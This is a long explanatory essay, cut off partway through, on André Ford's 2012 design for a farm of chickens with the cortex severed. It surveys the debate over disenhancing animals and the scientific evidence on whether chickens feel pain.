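# André Ford's headless chicken solution and the ethics of farming animals that cannot suffer

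## What Ford proposed and how people reacted

The headless chicken solution is a design for a poultry farm by André Ford, who in 2012 was an architecture student at the Royal College of Art in London. In his design, a surgeon would cut each chicken's higher brain off from its brain stem, the lower part of the brain that controls breathing, heartbeat and other basic functions. The bird would stay alive and keep growing. Ford believed it would feel nothing, so farmers could pack such birds much more tightly than ordinary chickens. He exhibited drawings and a model, but did not build the farm or operate on any chickens.

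The project bears on a debate in animal ethics about disenhancement. To disenhance an animal is to remove or reduce one of its capacities, such as sight or the ability to suffer, usually with the stated aim of improving its welfare. An animal's welfare is how well its life goes for the animal itself. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that people can wrong it and not merely damage it. Ford wanted his operation to take away the chicken's sentience, which is its capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. It is difficult to say how this would affect the chicken's welfare and moral status.

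His subject was the broiler, a chicken raised for meat. Britain was then raising and killing about 800 million broilers a year, according to We Make Money Not Art's *Farming the Unconscious*, a blog post that includes a long interview with Ford. The birds lived for six to seven weeks in windowless sheds of around 40,000. Breeders had selected them for such fast growth that many went lame and others died because their hearts and lungs could not keep up. *Chicken Run*, a Royal College of Art paper from about 2014 on designing better conditions for poultry, gives slightly lower figures, with 20,000 to 40,000 birds to a shed and slaughter at five to six weeks. It also reports that broilers in the 1950s took 120 days to reach 1.5 kilograms, while modern ones take 30.

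The industry has grown since Ford drew his plans. British slaughterhouses killed 95.6 million broilers in June 2026 and almost the same number in both April and May, according to the government's *Monthly statistics on the activity of UK hatcheries and UK poultry slaughterhouses* (2026). At that rate, they kill about 1.15 billion a year.

### The design

Ford first proposed removing the whole head. He then changed his mind, and told We Make Money Not Art that a surgical incision would separate the neocortex, which he held responsible for sensory perception, from the brain stem, leaving the head on. The name "headless chicken solution" therefore fits only the version he had dropped. In the blog's own summary, the surgeon instead removes the cerebral cortex altogether, and most of the press repeated this. Others wrote of lobotomy, or of brain death, as in HuffPost's *Could A Brain-Dead Chicken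 'Matrix' Solve Ethical Issues Of Factory Farming?* "Brain-dead" is the wrong word, since the system depends on a working brain stem. Ford did not go into the anatomical question of whether any of these operations would end feeling in a bird.

After the brain surgery, the bird would lose its feet, because it would never stand and would take up less room without them. Workers would then fix it in a frame and connect it to supply lines. Food, water and air would come in through what the blog calls an arterial network, and waste would leave the same way. Inhabitat, a design website, described one tube into the oesophagus for water and nutrients and a second tube for waste. Neither account explains what happens to the air when it reaches the bird.

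A chicken that hangs still will not put on much muscle, which is the meat the farmer sells. Ford replied that the brain stem controls the metabolic side of muscle growth, but that the muscles also need exercise, which some form of physical resistance might provide. He preferred electric shocks delivered through electrodes, an idea he took from research on growing meat in the laboratory.

About 1,000 birds make up one "leaf", and the leaves are part of a moving production system inside a building Ford named the Centre for Unconscious Farming. He designed the farm as his contribution to his studio at the college, which was studying how dense, vertical buildings could bring food production back into cities.

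Reports conflict on how much space Ford's system would save. Inhabitat said it would fit nearly four chickens in 10 cubic feet, up from one. Gizmodo's *The Future of Farming Is Brain-Dead Chickens?* gave nearly the same numbers in square feet. Cubic feet must be right, or at least much closer. At 10 square feet each, 40,000 birds would need a floor of some 37,000 square metres, which is more than five football pitches and far larger than a real broiler shed. At 10 cubic feet each, they would need about 11,300 cubic metres, the volume of a building 100 metres long, 20 metres wide and a little under six metres high. On that reading, a shed that now holds 40,000 birds would hold close to 160,000. Most of the gain presumably comes from filling the space above the flock, which birds living on the floor leave empty.

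Ford also proposed using the slaughtered chickens' blood to feed a nursery of rare orchids grown without soil. He called this an ancillary part of the proposal, meant to show how alike the two organisms are once the chicken has lost its senses. In his view, the chicken and the orchid were then the same chemical elements in two different forms.

### How big it would have to be

If the whole British industry had adopted the design, surgeons would have had to perform 800 million operations a year, or about 25 a second around the clock. Even if each operation took only a minute, which seems quick for brain surgery and a double amputation, about 1,500 would have to be under way at any moment. At today's slaughter figures, the rate would be 36 operations a second.

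A life of six and a half weeks allows eight flocks a year, so about 100 million birds would be alive at any one time, filling 100,000 leaves. Official counts suggest that this is the right order of magnitude. *Livestock populations in the United Kingdom at 1 June 2025* (2025) records 121 million broilers on British farms on that date, when the industry was killing more birds than in 2012.

Ford did not say in his interviews how old the bird would be at surgery. This is a serious gap for his own purposes, because a chick operated on at three weeks rather than on its first day would already have spent about half its life as an ordinary broiler, with all the problems he saw in that life. He also did not mention anaesthetic, how many birds would die during surgery, who or what would perform it, or the cost.

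Some readers noticed practical problems at once. In *You've been living in a dream world, Ginger* (2012), a thread on the community website MetaFilter, one commenter pointed out that the harnesses in Ford's pictures fit birds of a single size. Chicks grow, so workers would have to keep moving them into larger harnesses and changing the tubes. Every tube can let in infection, and bacterial film makes medical tubing hard to clean. The surgery needs trained staff and far cleaner surroundings than a shed. The commenter guessed that each bird would need at least three times the usual dose of antibiotics over its life. The general point looks sound even if that figure is wrong. A conventional shed is cheap partly because the chickens walk to the feeder and feed themselves, whereas Ford's design needs equipment to feed them.

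### Ford's reasons

Ford gave an environmental argument and a welfare argument. In e-mails to HuffPost he wrote that livestock caused 18% of all greenhouse gas emissions, that world demand for meat would double by 2050, and that poultry would account for 40% of the increase.

More recent figures are lower. The 18% comes from a 2006 report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which put livestock's share of emissions at 14.5% in 2013 and 12% in 2023, as Manila Bulletin's *Livestock produces 12% of human greenhouse gases* (2023) reported. The drop does not mean that farming became a third cleaner. FAO explained in 2013 that its absolute estimate agreed with the one from 2006, and that the two percentages were not comparable because they set livestock against world totals for different periods. In 2023 FAO projected that demand for products from land animals would rise 20% by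 2050, according to Farming News' *New FAO report maps pathways towards lower livestock emissions*. The two forecasts start from different years, but a 20% rise is still far less than a doubling.

A bigger problem with the environmental case is that poultry causes only 9% of livestock emissions, or about 1% of all human emissions. In an interview with Mukherjee (2012), *The Headless Chicken Project*, Ford said that he wanted to consolidate the industry and bring production closer to the people who eat the meat, which would shorten the meat's journey to them. But most of poultry's carbon emissions come from growing the feed, for example where farmers clear forest for soya, as *Chicken Run* notes. A chicken without a working cortex would still need feed, though perhaps less because it would not walk about. Ford did not claim that it would eat less.

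Ford also defended his proposal on welfare grounds. He told Mukherjee that welfare in existing systems was "wholly inadequate", and in e-mails to HuffPost he extended that criticism to free-range farms, writing that "free range" was a badge that let consumers avoid the real problems with eating meat. He argued that production will become denser whatever anyone thinks of it, because people want cheap meat. He told Mukherjee that "desensitisation" was his answer to how farmers could increase density and improve welfare at the same time.

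Ford told We Make Money Not Art that people should stop using the word "animal" for the thing that becomes their dinner, because chickens bred for meat are simply a crop. He said that people "do not, and cannot" give such products a decent level of welfare, and concluded that "welfare should be removed entirely".

This claim differs from the one he made to Mukherjee. Improving a chicken's welfare makes its life go better for the chicken, while removing its welfare leaves nobody for whom life could go better or worse. Ford treated the two as the same idea, and much of the argument over disenhancement is about whether they are.

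Ford's premise that chickens cannot be given good welfare is also open to challenge. A MetaFilter commenter whose family had raised free-range broilers that year replied that good welfare is hard and expensive but not impossible. Predators had taken about 20% of the flock, and a fair price for the rest worked out at around $12 a pound, more than the family charged for beef. She concluded that people should eat less chicken. Another commenter answered that society will never provide decent welfare if it makes a common food unaffordable for any part of the population, and that in that sense Ford was right. They disagreed about whether to treat demand for cheap chicken as fixed, as Ford did. If it is not fixed, his argument from necessity fails and the operation has to be defended on its own merits.

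### Plan or provocation?

When the interviewer from We Make Money Not Art asked how much of this was provocation, Ford said he would call the solution "pragmatic, not cynical". Some of his conduct fits that description. He revised the surgery and had an answer ready on how the muscles would grow. When Mukherjee asked him about activists who called the project demented, he said offence is an individual reaction and has no bearing on whether an idea is useful.

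Other evidence points the opposite way. The orchids serve no purpose on a farm, and Ford called the project "almost effortlessly provocative" and said it would be great if it made anyone think about their diet. When meat eaters told him they were disgusted, he offered an argument borrowed from Jonathan Safran Foer's book *Eating Animals*. If superior intelligence entitles humans to eat chickens, a more intelligent species that came to occupy the planet would be entitled to eat humans, and he asked how they would like to be farmed. This is an argument against eating meat, so it would be an odd one to make if he wanted to sell more of it. Ford also said that he was in denial about his own impending return to vegetarianism.

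Many people took it as satire or art. One MetaFilter commenter compared it to "A Modest Proposal", Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire recommending that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. Inhabitat wondered whether Ford's real aim was to make people reconsider industrial farming by taking it to its logical conclusion. His own college seems to have seen it similarly, since *Chicken Run* calls the design a "monstrous vision" and groups it with an artist's sculptures of feathers and bones as work that casts light on the ethics of chicken farming.

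Ford probably meant the argument seriously and the building much less so. He defended his reasoning too consistently for the project to be a joke, but he left out much of what a real proposal would need. The objections about tubing and antibiotics apply to the building but not to the argument, which would be just as awkward if someone found a cheap and clean way to do the same thing.

The idea was not wholly Ford's. FoodNavigator's *'Brainless chicken' suggestion under fire* reported that it came to him after he read the philosopher Paul Thompson on blind chickens, which seem to mind crowding less than sighted ones do. *Chicken Run* credits a 1993 *Baltimore Sun* essay by Robert Burruss, who predicted that egg and meat producers would one day behead their birds and keep them alive on industrial heart-lung machines. Burruss's prediction is close to Ford's first version, in which the chickens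 really were headless.

### The reception

Animal welfare organisations opposed the proposal. Philip Lymbery, chief executive of the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, called such systems "grotesque and macabre" in comments published by FoodNavigator. He said that chickens are sentient beings who deserve respect, and that many farmers already use higher-welfare methods successfully. The second point is a direct reply to Ford's "cannot". The first is a weaker reply, because Ford's purpose was to produce chickens that are not sentient. It is a reason not to operate on a bird that can still feel, but it does not settle what anyone owes the bird afterwards. Karen Davis of United Poultry Concerns, an American group that campaigns for chickens, questioned whether removing parts of the brain would end the suffering.

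In October 2012, Compassion in World Farming (2012) discussed the project again in an article on vertical farming. It presented Ford's farm as the dystopian vision, alongside a utopian one by three South Korean students, a tower of spiralling pastures where cows could roam. The organisation was open to vertical farms in general but asked whether they would merely move factory farming from the country into the city.

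Two websites that had some sympathy with Ford's motive objected to the surgery. Inhabitat said that lobotomising chickens was arguably cruel in itself. ZME Science, a science blog, agreed, and added that the practice would spread to pigs and cattle and might end with human clones raised for their organs. The blog gave no reason to expect the spread to humans, but the spread to pigs and cattle is plausible, since Ford's reasoning isn't specific to chickens.

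The farming press did not take the project very seriously. Farmers Weekly's *Brain removal is good for chickens* called it "a bit OTT" and ended with a remark about what people do at art college. Food Magazine, an Australian trade title, asked its readers whether the idea was more humane or even crueller. Technology sites were more amused than outraged. io9's *Holy crap, it's The Matrix for chickens* took its joke from the 1999 film in which machines keep unconscious humans in pods, and noted that Ford had not yet built his "zombie chicken honeycomb". Gizmodo described the birds as fleshy vegetables and asked whether that could be any worse than how they live now.

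Several commentators thought this comparison was the real issue. Ethics Alarms' *Matrix Chicken Ethics* asked whether the system would be more ethical than current factory farming, less ethical, or no different. Patheos' *Moral Intuitions Quiz* (2012) made the fullest attempt at an answer in December. The blogger's friends had mostly reacted with disgust, but the blogger did not think disgust was enough. The blogger argued that anyone who rejects Ford's farm while existing farms continue must believe his is meaningfully worse. People may hesitate only because choosing a new system feels like approving of it, while tolerating the old one feels neutral, but the blogger argued that keeping the current system is also a choice.

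The same post considered two arguments for preferring existing farms to Ford's. The first is that animals' pain gives people a reason to improve farming, so removing it would make the new system harder to change. The blogger was sceptical, because the brutality of factory farming is well known and most people accept it. The second is that it is bad for people to get into the habit of switching off other creatures' senses. The blogger took this seriously, but doubted that it was worse than the habit of tormenting them. The blogger concluded that if farmers are going to raise animals in such conditions anyway, Ford's way is better, but that it would be better still not to raise animals in conditions where they would be better off brain-dead.

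The post ended by asking those who disapproved whether they also objected to laboratory-grown meat, which involves no animal at all. If they didn't, the factory look of the proposal was probably not what bothered them. A MetaFilter commenter had considered the same distinction in February. The commenter was uneasy about destroying the conscious part of an existing chicken, "for reasons I cannot yet grasp". But if a mutation kept the bird from ever developing a conscious brain, the commenter could not see an ethical difference between it and meat grown in a vat.

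## Would it improve the chickens' welfare?

Paul Thompson, the philosopher Ford had been reading, presented blind chickens as a puzzle, though some press reports on Ford's project called him a proponent of the "blind chicken solution". On 4 December 2001 the American radio programme *Morning Edition* broadcast his comments on a strain of chickens that are blind because of an accidental mutation, as part of its coverage of a National Academy of Sciences meeting on genetically modified animals. According to United Poultry Concerns' *Cloned Chickens, Facially Disfigured Chicks, & Blinded Hens*, he said that these birds "don't mind being crowded together so much as normal chickens do". He called it a "philosophical conundrum" that using them would be more humane if only the welfare of the individual animal matters, yet anyone you ask finds the idea "absolutely horrendous".

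In Thompson's slides, *…Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*, the quotation is slightly more cautious: "almost everybody that you ask". The campaign group nevertheless complained that he had called the crowding of blinded hens a "humane" solution. In another article, United Poultry Concerns put the heading "The Blind Chicken Solution" above its account of what he had called the "blind chicken problem", and the press may have taken the label from there.

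Thompson set out the conundrum in a 2008 paper. Standard theories of what people owe to animals seem to favour disenhancement, or at least give no special reason to oppose it. A utilitarian, for example, judges actions by their effect on total welfare and so should welcome hens that suffer less. Yet most people feel it is wrong to produce blind hens, or cows that feel nothing. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* (Schultz-Bergin, 2014) describes this as a tension between intuitions and rational arguments. Thompson found that attempts to justify the intuition tend to contain fallacies or assume what they are meant to prove.

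Shriver and McConnachie (2018) explain in *Genetically Modifying Livestock for Improved Welfare* that he sorted the critics into three groups. Some think disgust has moral weight in itself, some think the change harms the animal in ways supporters have missed, and others think it violates the integrity of the species. He did not believe any of them had succeeded. He regarded disgust, for instance, as an aesthetic response with no moral force against a practical chance to relieve animals' distress.

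Thompson also raised an objection about the character of the people involved, rather than any harm to the chickens. His slides suggest that the public may see scientists and poultry companies as willing to do anything to protect profits. The Online Ethics Center illustrates the point by comparing a small factory owner, who has to accept the terms of competition, with market leaders, who influence those terms. Their workers face the same conditions, but there seems to be a moral difference between the owners. An industry that blinds its hens instead of giving them more room might deserve criticism on these grounds even if the hens are better off.

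### The blind hens

The conundrum arises only if blind hens are better off, and for years the evidence for this was a single experiment. In 1985 Ali and Cheng compared sighted hens with hens from a line blind from hatching, when both groups were 20 to 28 weeks old. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) recounts that the blind hens laid more eggs, ate less feed and had less damage to their feathers and combs. They did not peck at each other's feathers or cannibalise each other, which are serious problems in large flocks of laying hens. Body weight, egg weight and physiological signs of stress were similar in the two groups. The blind birds bred poorly, because the males had trouble making contact with the hens, but Ali and Cheng thought that blind hens might still be under less stress overall.

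Two later experiments, by groups that included some of Sandøe's co-authors, gave much worse results. Collins and colleagues (2011) studied chicks from a different line, also blind from hatching. In an unpublished follow-up, Haldane and colleagues compared that line with sighted chickens and with a line that hatches sighted and goes blind before adulthood. They observed the birds from hatching to ten weeks and again as adults.

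Chickens normally stay close together and do the same thing at the same time, but the blind birds did both less. They sometimes walked in circles or pecked at the air, and they often bumped into furniture and each other. Sighted adults spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6% for hens that had gone blind later and 8.2% for hens blind from hatching. Both blind lines weighed less than the sighted birds from 14 days of age. In Haldane's experiment, nearly 30% of the chicks blind from hatching died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones. Collins also recorded more early deaths among blind chicks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

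Sandøe and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the sighted hens were in worse condition in the 1985 experiment than in the later ones. The 1985 hens suffered a lot of feather-pecking and cannibalism, so almost any other group would have looked healthy by comparison. The age of the birds probably matters too. Blind chicks have the most trouble finding food in their first two weeks, but Ali and Cheng started measuring at 20 weeks, when any chick that could not feed itself had already died.

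The deaths and low weights are good evidence of poor welfare. The social findings are harder to interpret, because a blind hen might simply want less company. Sandøe and colleagues find this very implausible and think she still needs other hens but cannot keep up with them. Shriver and McConnachie warn against judging such cases without evidence, since people regularly underestimate how happy blind or paralysed humans are. The measurements so far mostly suggest that blind hens are worse off.

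These studies all examined blindness, and the case for blind hens is based on problems in egg farming. Ford was designing for broilers, and blindness would not help with their lameness or heart failure.

### Does the welfare-only view survive?

Even if blind hens are worse off, some other disenhancement might make hens better off. Sandøe and colleagues therefore also defend the "welfare-only view", that only the welfare of those affected matters in how people treat animals. They mostly assume hedonism, the view that welfare is the balance of good and bad feelings.

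They argue against John Webster, who criticized utilitarianism in 2011 using the examples of blind hens in battery cages and pigs engineered to lose their sentience. The pig example is close to what Ford wanted for chickens. Webster argued that a welfare-only view must accept any change that raises welfare as better than current farming. Blind hens have higher welfare, he said, but breeding them is not better than current farming, so the view must be false.

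Besides disputing the claim about the hens, Sandøe and colleagues point out that a change can be better than current practice without being the right thing to do. They compare blind hens with enriched cages, which give hens perches, a nest and somewhere to dust-bathe. Someone could think these cages are the least bad system available and still oppose them, because they may delay a free-range system with equally few deaths. Someone who cares only about welfare could object to blind hens for the same reason, but only if a better system would be likely, not just possible, without them.

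They also explain the intuition as a distrust of quick technical fixes, which is sensible in everyday life because such fixes to complex biological problems usually fail. But this distrust doesn't help us judge a case where, by assumption, the fix works and nothing better is available. In that case, they argue, anyone who objects has to explain why some other principle matters more than the animals' suffering.

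This is a good defence, but like Ford's it takes for granted that intensive farming will continue, as Sandøe and colleagues say openly.

### Shriver's argument

Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, proposed changing farm animals' genes so that pain would not bother them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should prevent unnecessary suffering when they can.
2. Factory farming causes a great deal of it.
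3. Animals that lack the unpleasantness of pain would suffer less on factory farms.
4. Too few people will become vegetarian to end this suffering.
5. People would eat modified animals if this freed them from responsibility for suffering and cost them little.
6. Farmers can produce such animals without much burden on consumers.
7. Replacing current livestock with such animals would therefore prevent unnecessary suffering, so people ought to do it.

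The proposal depends on a distinction between two dimensions of pain. The sensory dimension is the pain's location, intensity and quality, such as whether it is sharp or burning. The affective dimension is how unpleasant it is. In humans, the affective dimension depends mainly on two brain areas, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate report that they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant, and morphine has a similar effect. Conversely, one patient with damage to a sensory area felt something vaguely unpleasant but could not describe where it was or what it was like.

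Animals cannot report how unpleasant pain is, so researchers look at which places they avoid. If experimenters repeatedly press a rat's sore paw in a dark chamber, the rat comes to prefer a light one. Rats with a damaged anterior cingulate do not develop this preference, though they still pull the paw away.

Shriver relied on two experiments with mice. Wei and colleagues (2002) bred mice without AC1 and AC8, two enzymes that help strengthen connections between neurons in the anterior cingulate. The mice reacted normally to a hot plate and to heat on the tail. When the researchers injected a paw with formalin, an irritant, the mice licked it far less than normal mice over the next few hours. Injecting the anterior cingulate with a drug that makes up for the missing enzymes fully restored the licking. Removing the enzymes therefore seems to reduce lasting pain but not sudden pain.

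Sun and colleagues (2008) looked for a gene that is highly active in the anterior cingulate but not in other brain areas, and chose the one for a protein called P311. Mice without P311 were as sensitive to heat and touch as other mice, but did not learn to avoid a place where they had received formalin, a painful irritant. Shriver took this as a sign that pain no longer bothered them, but they might have minded the pain and failed to connect it with the place. Shriver acknowledged that the test partly measures learning, but he treated impaired learning mainly as a practical difficulty, since animals that don't learn from pain will get more bruises.

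His candidates for modification were cows and pigs. He reported that P311 probably works similarly in all mammals, a claim that does not cover chickens. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anaesthe-steak™*, a blog post about his paper, added that the animals might still feel fear and anxiety, and that farmers might take less care of animals they believed felt no pain. The post still concluded that total suffering would probably fall. In a reply to a comment, its author called the change a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some better off and nobody worse off, but this holds only if farmers do not become careless.

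### Would people give up meat, or accept this kind?

Shriver supported his pessimism about vegetarianism with American figures. Meat consumption rose from 190 pounds a person in 1975, when Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* appeared, to 222 pounds in 2007. The FAO also projects that world demand for meat will rise. Vegetarianism is therefore very unlikely to end factory farming soon.

The argument also has to address the alternatives, such as campaigning for people to eat less meat or for better farms. Shriver noted that Californians had recently voted to give laying hens more space, but doubted that people would keep paying more while cheaper eggs were available from other states. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a prediction about shoppers and doesn't show that reform fails.

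It is less clear that people would accept the animals. Surveys have consistently found that many people oppose eating genetically modified animals, and the Oxford post mentions a survey in which vegetarians and animal protection supporters strongly opposed pain-free animals even for laboratory use. Shriver and McConnachie reply that the general surveys did not ask about changes made for the animals' benefit. In their own preliminary online survey, most people accepted cows modified to have no horns, which would not need painful dehorning. Answers were more favourable when the question gave welfare as the purpose. But Shriver and McConnachie expect people to react very differently to "headless chickens" or painless animals than to hornless cows. Their survey therefore gives only weak support to Shriver's original proposal and even less to Ford's.

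Shriver believed that business could succeed where moral appeals had not, because pain-free meat would not threaten the profits of large meat companies and might even give some of them an advantage. Breeders would also need to make the genetic change only once. He answered people who find such animals unnatural by quoting Singer and Jim Mason's example of the modern turkey, whose breast is so large that it can reproduce only by artificial insemination. He took more seriously the worry that approving these animals would encourage companies to make profitable changes that harm animals.

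He would have preferred an end to eating factory-farmed meat to his own proposal. In a footnote, he also preferred meat grown from cells, because it would remove any doubt about whether an animal was suffering, but he was unsure how soon anyone could produce it. In 2018 he and McConnachie still ranked modified livestock above current farming but below plant-based diets and meat grown from cells. They wanted research to continue because those alternatives might not succeed, and they gave most attention to modest changes such as resistance to disease.

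They also argued that removing pain would not remove pleasure, since people born unable to feel pain enjoy things normally. They made one exception, for the "chickens" in a thought experiment by Gary Comstock, which have no eyes, ears, nerve endings or awareness. If Ford's surgery works, the same exception applies to his chickens, so this part of their defence does not cover them.

In *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, Shriver (2020) called for a law requiring that genetically modified animals suffer no more than their parent stock, with an exception for research. He adapted this rule from a principle of the philosopher Bernard Rollin. He now described animals with little or no capacity to suffer as much more speculative than disease-resistant or hornless ones, and thought it would be very hard to know whether their welfare had improved. A bird engineered to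 feel nothing would easily satisfy his rule, because the rule covers suffering but not the loss of pleasure.

Shriver (2021), in *The Welfarist Account of Disenhancement as Applied to Nonhuman Animals*, proposed defining "enhancement" and "disenhancement" by how a change affects an animal's welfare in its particular circumstances. By that definition, a loss of pain that makes life better in a factory farm would be an enhancement. "Disenhancement" more usually means the loss of a capacity, which lets people agree on what happened to the animal before they argue about whether it benefited.

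### What an animal without suffering would miss

Monsó and Hintze, in *For their own good?*, agree that animals unable to suffer would be better off than farm animals are now. But they call disenhancement a defeatist solution because it changes the animal to suit a bad environment. Their example is Wilbur, an imaginary pig whom scientists altered as an embryo so that he has no unpleasant feelings.

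Part of their case is hedonist. Wilbur might enjoy things less without anything bad to compare them with. He might also miss out on the absorption of doing a task that is neither too easy nor too hard, since a task that can never frustrate or worry him is hardly a challenge. They admit that the second point is speculative, and that some theories treat good and bad feelings as independent.

Their main objection is that a hedonist account leaves out other things that make a life good. If Wilbur cannot miss a companion, he cannot grieve, and his friendships become shallow and interchangeable. He would have less reason to act, because boredom and discomfort help drive animals to explore. He would also be less able to care for others, and some experimental evidence supports this. Rats on an anti-anxiety drug were much less likely to free a trapped rat, although they would still open the same kind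 of container to get chocolate.

They add that Wilbur could no longer resist how people treat him, which they regard as a loss of political participation. Political participation is harder to accept as a separate good, since the ability to protest seems valuable mostly because there is something to protest. The points about friendship and care are more persuasive.

Shriver and McConnachie argue that anything good for an animal must connect with its own experience. This works well against abstract ideals such as the integrity of a species, but less well here, since a pig's companions plainly matter to the pig. A different problem for Monsó and Hintze is that most farm animals currently get very little friendship or freedom to explore, so a disenhanced animal would lose these goods only if farms would otherwise have provided them.

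### Four chickens compared

Whether Ford's proposal would improve the chickens' welfare depends heavily on the alternatives. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose each score is the balance of good and bad feelings over a chicken's whole life.

| Chicken | Welfare score | Difference from an ordinary broiler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary broiler | −10 | 0 |
| Broiler with reduced pain | −4 | +6 |
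| Ford's bird, if it never feels anything | 0 | +10 |
| Well-kept chicken | +5 | +15 |

Ford's bird comes second with a score of zero, because it has no feelings to add up, not because it has a moderately good life. A chicken that never hatched would also score zero, so judged only by chickens' feelings, Ford's farm does exactly as well as a field of beans or a vat of cultured meat. Ford described his proposal more accurately when he said that welfare should be "removed entirely" than when he said it would improve welfare.

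The score of zero also depends on operating before the bird can suffer. If the surgery took place three weeks into a life of six and a half weeks, and a broiler's suffering were spread evenly over its life, the bird would score about −4.6, slightly worse than the broiler with reduced pain. But broilers probably suffer less in the early weeks, because their leg and heart problems get worse as they grow heavier.

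The hedonist should choose Ford's farm over the ordinary shed, but reject it if the same chickens would otherwise be kept well. Usually nobody knows which would happen, so let *p* be the chance that rejecting Ford's farm leads to well-kept chickens, with ordinary sheds as the only other outcome. The expected score per bird from rejecting it is then 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 10. This is higher than Ford's zero only if *p* is more than two-thirds, and higher than the score for the broiler with reduced pain only if *p* is more than two-fifths.

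These thresholds assume the same number of birds in every system. Well-kept chickens cost more, so people would probably buy fewer of them. If 30 well-kept chickens replaced every 100 broilers, their total score would be +150 instead of +500, and a hedonist who cares about total welfare would reject Ford's farm only if *p* were above about 87%. Shriver's pessimism about eating habits suggests a low value for *p*. Monsó and Hintze want researchers to spend their time and money on better environments for farm animals, and that work would raise *p*.

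## Would the chickens really feel nothing?

Ford's bird scores zero for welfare only if the surgery ends all feeling. He took this for granted, and his reasoning seems to have been:

1. An animal needs a working cerebral cortex to feel anything.
2. The surgery removes the chicken's cortex or disconnects it from the brain stem.
3. The chicken therefore feels nothing.

The conclusion that the chickens would feel nothing follows if both of Ford's premises are true. But chickens do not have the kind of cortex he had in mind, and scientists disagree about whether even mammals need a cortex to feel.

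### What the surgeon would have to cut

A mammal's cerebral cortex is a layered sheet of neurons, which birds lack. Trebilcock (2015), in *Investigating the electrical response of the brain of the domestic chicken*, explains that the upper part of a bird's forebrain is an enlarged pallium, whose neurons mostly form clusters. Researchers now believe that the pallium performs much the same functions as the mammalian cortex, sometimes better, though they used to think its structure made the bird brain primitive. Ford's "neocortex" must therefore mean the pallium or part of it.

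It is not clear which part of a chicken's brain is responsible for pain. When something damages the chicken's skin, nerve endings called nociceptors send signals through the spinal cord to the brain stem and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The thalamus then passes information about the body to the pallium. Trebilcock identified two places that receive this information as likely sites for pain, one near the top front of the brain and one farther back, but nobody had shown that either was responsible. Shriver's work does not help identify the site, because it concerns two areas of the mammalian cortex that have no agreed counterparts in birds.

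Removing the pallium would destroy it, but separating it from the brain stem would leave it alive inside the skull if its blood supply survived. A surgeon would have to cut every pathway running up from the thalamus and every pathway running back down, on both sides of the brain, while sparing the blood vessels. The separated pallium would receive no pain signals from the body, which is most of what Ford wanted, but he would need a further argument that it felt nothing at all. Nobody could find out by watching the bird, because the pallium could no longer move it.

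### Pain and nociception

Nociception is the process by which the nervous system detects and responds to harmful stimuli. Pain is a conscious experience, usually triggered by nociception. A person who touches a hot pan pulls away before it hurts, and in principle an animal could pull away without ever feeling pain.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to pain, especially in chickens. *Pain issues in poultry* (Gentle, 2011) describes an experiment in which Gentle and a colleague pulled out chickens' feathers one by one. The birds flapped and called at first, but soon crouched with their heads down and stopped moving. Their blood pressure still rose with every feather. Their brain waves looked like those of sleep or of the frozen state some animals enter when a predator catches them. Gentle thought the birds might have been suppressing the pain, but did not know.

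*Effects of noxious stimuli on the electroencephalogram of anaesthetised chickens* (McIlhone, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2018) concludes that no behaviour or set of behaviours reliably shows pain in birds. The researchers tried recording brain activity instead. They lightly anaesthetised ten chickens, placed electrodes under the skin of the head, and then pinched and plucked the birds, touched them with a rod heated to 55°C and gave them electric shocks. This method reliably picks up a response in mammals, but in the chickens only the shock had any effect, and it changed just one of the three measures. McIlhone and colleagues attribute this to the method, since these stimuli clearly bother conscious chickens. Trebilcock put electrodes inside the brain and did not find a consistent response either.

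Experiments with painkillers provide better evidence. In *Do Laying Hens with Keel Bone Fractures Experience Pain?*, Nasr, Nicol and Murrell (2012) trained 58 hens to fly down from a perch for a mealworm. Thirty-five had a fractured keel, the large breastbone that anchors the flight muscles. After an injection of the opioid butorphanol, the injured hens took an average of 12.5 seconds to come down from a 100-centimetre perch, compared with 16.9 seconds after salt water. The drug made almost no difference to the uninjured hens. Flying down for food is a voluntary act rather than a reflex, so the simplest explanation is that the fractures hurt. The drug might instead have changed the hens' mood, and Nasr and colleagues draw their conclusion tentatively.

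### Gentle's experiments

Michael Gentle, who worked at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, studied pain in chickens by looking at the role of attention. Distraction can make pain less intense for people. He thought that if it did the same for chickens, their pain must have a cognitive component and not be mere nociception.

He injected crystals of sodium urate, the substance that causes gout, into a chicken's ankle joint. Within half an hour the bird lifted that leg and stood on the other. After 45 to 90 minutes it spent most of its time sitting and dozing, and if someone made it walk, it staggered. The inflammation lasted at least three hours.

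Gentle (2001), in *Attentional Shifts Alter Pain Perception in the Chicken*, reports that this behaviour depended on the bird's surroundings. Alone in a bare cage, the chickens spent 93% of their time limping, sitting or standing on one leg. This fell to 59% in a pen with wood shavings and a companion, where they had already lived for three days, and to 46% in a pen they had never seen before. Hens about to lay an egg showed no lameness for up to two hours while they looked for somewhere to nest. After laying, they ate a little and then stood on one leg or sat down.

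The new pen also reduced the inflammation, which Gentle measured from the skin temperature over the joint, so the birds were not merely ignoring the leg. He concluded that chickens are conscious of pain.

This is suggestive, but a nervous system could rank finding a nest above protecting a joint without feeling anything about either. Gentle accepted that a bird might stop showing pain and still have it. In 2001 he took the ease of distracting the birds as a sign that the pain from the crystals was not severe, but in 2011 he described it as severe.

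Two studies from 1997 looked at what happens when chickens lose some or all of the forebrain. In *Effects of Caudolateral Neostriatal Ablations on Pain-Related Behaviour in the Chicken*, Gentle, Hunter and Corr (1997) removed a region towards the back and side of the forebrain. Five days later they cut off a third of each bird's beak. Chickens normally peck less after this, presumably because it hurts. Birds given a sham operation pecked less, as did birds with damage to a different part of the forebrain, but the birds without the region pecked as much as before.

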